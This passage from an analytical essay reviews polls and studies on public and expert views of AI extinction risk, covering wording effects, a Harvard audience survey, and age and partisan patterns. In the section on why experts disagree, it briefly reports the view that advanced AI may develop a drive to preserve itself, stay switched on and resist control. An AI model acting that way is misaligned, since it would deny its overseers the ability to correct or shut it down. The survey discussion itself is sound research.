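People in most other countries seem more hopeful. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it polled. But people can feel positive about AI without consenting to a superintelligence, so the survey doesn't show that Häggström's majority exists anywhere.

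Some evidence from the United States supports the idea that people fear AI because they haven't tried it, but comparisons between countries show the opposite pattern. In a March 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 47 percent of Americans expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 62 percent of those who had seen AI used but never used it themselves. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that in Gallup's study, people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future.

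### How wording changes answers about extinction

Not all of Quinnipiac's 73 percent are predicting the end of humanity. The table compares that poll with a YouGov survey, a poll described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and a poll of 3,008 registered voters that Jain (2026) presents for the magazine The Argument in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

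| Poll | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned they are that future AI "could potentially threaten" human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Express Tribune | Whether there is a risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds see a risk |
| YouGov | How concerned they are that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
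| Jain | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% say it is likely |

These answers conflict less than they seem to. Someone with a P(doom) of 5 percent could tell Quinnipiac that she was somewhat concerned and tell The Argument that extinction was unlikely. YouGov's question covers every technology, including AI, but still produced a much lower figure than Quinnipiac's, probably because YouGov asked about what *will* happen and Quinnipiac about what *could*. The polls also differ in date and in how they recruited people. YouGov relies on volunteers who join its online panel, and Roser left such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly biased.

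None of these figures can be used as an estimate of the public's P(doom), and none shows which danger people have in mind. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. A voter in the larger group might care more about who controls AI than about alignment.

Questions about the pace of AI give steadier results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent held that view and 16 percent were not sure. A May poll by YouGov (2026) put the share who held it at 71 percent.

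Pollsters can also mention a disadvantage of going slowly. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The poll probably overstates how much voters would give up to go slowly, since "careful" is an attractive word and voters weren't told how far behind China the US might fall.

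### An hour of argument at Harvard

Polls show what people think but not what would change their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

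About 180 people came, and 89 completed anonymous surveys on their phones both before and after the event. In each survey, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies developing AI "proceed largely unimpeded".

The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, though 61 percent of people did not change their answer. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was already 93 percent and rose to 96 percent.

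The effect depended strongly on how much people already knew. The table leaves out the one person who had never heard of the topic.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

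The 20 percent of experts who lowered their estimates were only two people, so the last row is weak evidence. The trend across the other rows is clearer. All the groups started with similar estimates, but by the end the people who knew least tended to give the highest ones. They also gained the most confidence. Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But it could equally have happened because newcomers heard a skilled speaker and didn't yet know the best counterarguments.

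The study has no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a room with a persuasive author and then answering the same questions again. The audience had chosen to attend an event about extinction, and their average estimate beforehand was far above the 16 percent average among AI researchers in the 2023 survey from which Kestin and Soares adapted the question. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unconvinced. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, including possible social pressure to report a higher risk.

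Another problem with the table is that people rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, and someone whose mind had just changed might well have decided that she had known little before. No one checked whether the new estimates lasted until the following week.

### Why AI experts disagree

Familiarity with the arguments does not settle the matter, since AI experts also disagree. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group expects advanced AI to be an agent that develops a drive to preserve itself and is hard to control.

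The two camps also disagree about timing. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and 42 percent of the experts agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. This belief correlated strongly with others in the survey. Even so, 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which means that many of the doubters shared this view.

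Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety. Many did not know the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21 percent, but this seems to be an error, because in the results 63 percent had either never heard of the idea or only heard of it, which leaves 37 percent who knew at least a little about it.

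Field suggests that explaining the basic concepts would make communication about AI safety more effective. But the correlation between knowledge and worry could also arise because people who are already worried read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship on AI risk. At Harvard, people who said they knew more had not started out more worried than the rest.

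To test persuasion directly, Field gave each expert one of four short readings, chosen at random, and asked for their views before and after. Three of the readings warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI. This design is better than Harvard's because it includes a comparison group, but with fewer than 30 experts per reading, it could detect only fairly large differences.

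The survey also had a response rate of only 10 percent and predates some important advances. Kestin and Soares note that AI has since become good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade ahead of a 2021 forecast. Today, fewer experts would probably call AGI too distant to worry about.

### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, 10,800 participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about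 immediate harms, which remained their greater worry.

This is much stronger evidence than the Harvard study because participants were randomly assigned what to read. It does not fully answer the critics, because a survey that shows headlines to individuals can't show how legislatures divide their limited time or newspapers their front-page space, even though a reader can worry about two things at once.

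Recent polls are consistent with the experimental results. According to TechSpot, the share of employed Americans worried that AI will make their own job obsolete rose from 21 to 30 percent in a year. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals are now concerned that AI will end humanity, up from 42 percent in 2023.

### Hope, resignation and remoteness

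People's expectations of the future could affect their attitude to AI risk in three ways. Those who hope for large benefits could accept more danger. Those who believe change is inevitable could become resigned to the risk. And those who doubt that AI will transform anything could see both the promise and the danger as remote.

The evidence that hope works this way is suggestive at best. In the May poll by YouGov, young adults were more likely than older Americans to think AI will bring economic gains that benefit everyone. In a later poll by YouGov (2026), 28 percent of adults under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18 percent of older adults. But majorities in every age group said it was moving too fast, so if hope explains the difference, its effect was modest.

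People who are hopeful about AI are often cautious about it too. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a public that is optimistic about scientific advances but wants to slow AI development without stopping it. A person who expects AI to cure diseases may see no conflict between these views if she thinks the cures will still come after a delay. In Bostrom's model, too, people who expect enormous benefits often do best to wait a few years first.

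A proper test would ask people whether they would accept a specific trade-off, such as a cure for ageing in exchange for a 1, 5 or 20 percent risk of extinction, and would randomly vary the benefit, the risk and the date. It would also check Häggström's suspicion that the average person would refuse even a 1 percent risk.

There is less evidence that expecting superhuman AI makes people resigned to it, at least in what they say they want. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that a majority of American adults expected someone to develop superhuman AI. Yet nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that it is safe. At least a fifth of adults must therefore expect superhuman AI and still want strict control over its development. The institute campaigns on this issue, so its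 exact figures warrant caution. Common Dreams reports that a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters found similar support for a pause when it asked about a proposal in Congress.

People may be more resigned about politics than about technology. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. In a Fox News poll, 63 percent of voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Voters who want AI slowed down but expect nobody to do it have little reason to base their vote on the issue.

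That could explain an odd result in Jain's poll. Although 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 percent who thought it likely and did name AI. So about 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely made AI a priority, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters prioritized AI.

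Another possible explanation is that people worry less about a disaster that seems decades away than about this month's rent. Or they may choose "likely" in a survey without believing it firmly enough to act on it. Jain's figures don't show which explanation is correct. If people don't firmly believe their survey answers, their answers about extinction would also be a poor guide to how much they save for retirement.

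Other surveys show that people see AI as less dangerous to themselves than to society. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40 percent of Americans considered generative AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 23 percent considered it that risky for themselves. About as many expected benefits for society (22 percent) as for themselves (21 percent). This suggests that AI's dangers feel more remote to people than its benefits do.

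Field's experts fit the same pattern. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want AGI soon or as fast as possible, which suggests that its promise didn't seem remote to them. Most of the public also appears to expect AI to have large effects. Elon University's *Poll* found that more than half of American adults expected AI to have significant effects on key human abilities and behavior within ten years, and people expected more harm than good on all 12 traits in the survey. Believing that AI will be transformative can therefore make people more afraid without making them much more hopeful.

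### Whether the old, the sick and the poor want faster AI

Bostrom's model predicts that people who are old, ill or poor should want superintelligence sooner. The polls mostly show the opposite for age. Besides the YouGov result, the Fox News poll found that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too fast.

Nearly half of Americans aged 18 to 29, however, believe AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly 4 in 10 adults overall, according to Semafor's account of a survey by Gallup and Bentley University. Young adults' views of AI have worsened especially sharply (Gallup, 2026). McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, link their growing concern to jobs. Younger people thus seem more negative about AI's effects but slightly less inclined to say it is moving too fast, so which generation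 appears more worried can depend on the question asked.

Good evidence on income is hard to find, so the prediction about the poor is largely untested. The results on age don't refute Bostrom, because his model describes what would be good for people rather than what they say they want. His model also concerns a superintelligence that cures ageing, whereas someone who hears "AI" from a pollster may think of chatbots, data centers and her employer's plans. A retired person has little reason to worry about her own job, but she may not expect AI to give her another healthy decade. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, found Americans divided even about AI's effect on health care now.

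Poorer people might oppose rapid AI development if they doubted that they would benefit. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who expects those leaders to keep the best treatments for the rich has no reason to accept any risk under Bostrom's condition, so opposing rapid development is consistent with her self-interest.

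Many people answer such questions with others in mind. The Wisconsin survey suggests that they see AI as more dangerous for society than for themselves, and a question about the pace of AI in the United States is likely to make them think about the country as a whole.

Party loyalty also affects how people judge AI risk. After 2023, concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups were watching the same technology, and it is hard to see how the personal stakes could have changed so much for only one of them. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

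Comparing people by health would be the best test of Bostrom's prediction, because serious illness shortens a person's time horizon at any age. Someone with a disease that AI might soon help cure could want AI development to move much faster than a healthy person would. Polls that report views on AI by respondents' health are also hard to find, but pollsters could ask seriously ill and healthy people of the same age how long they would be willing to wait.
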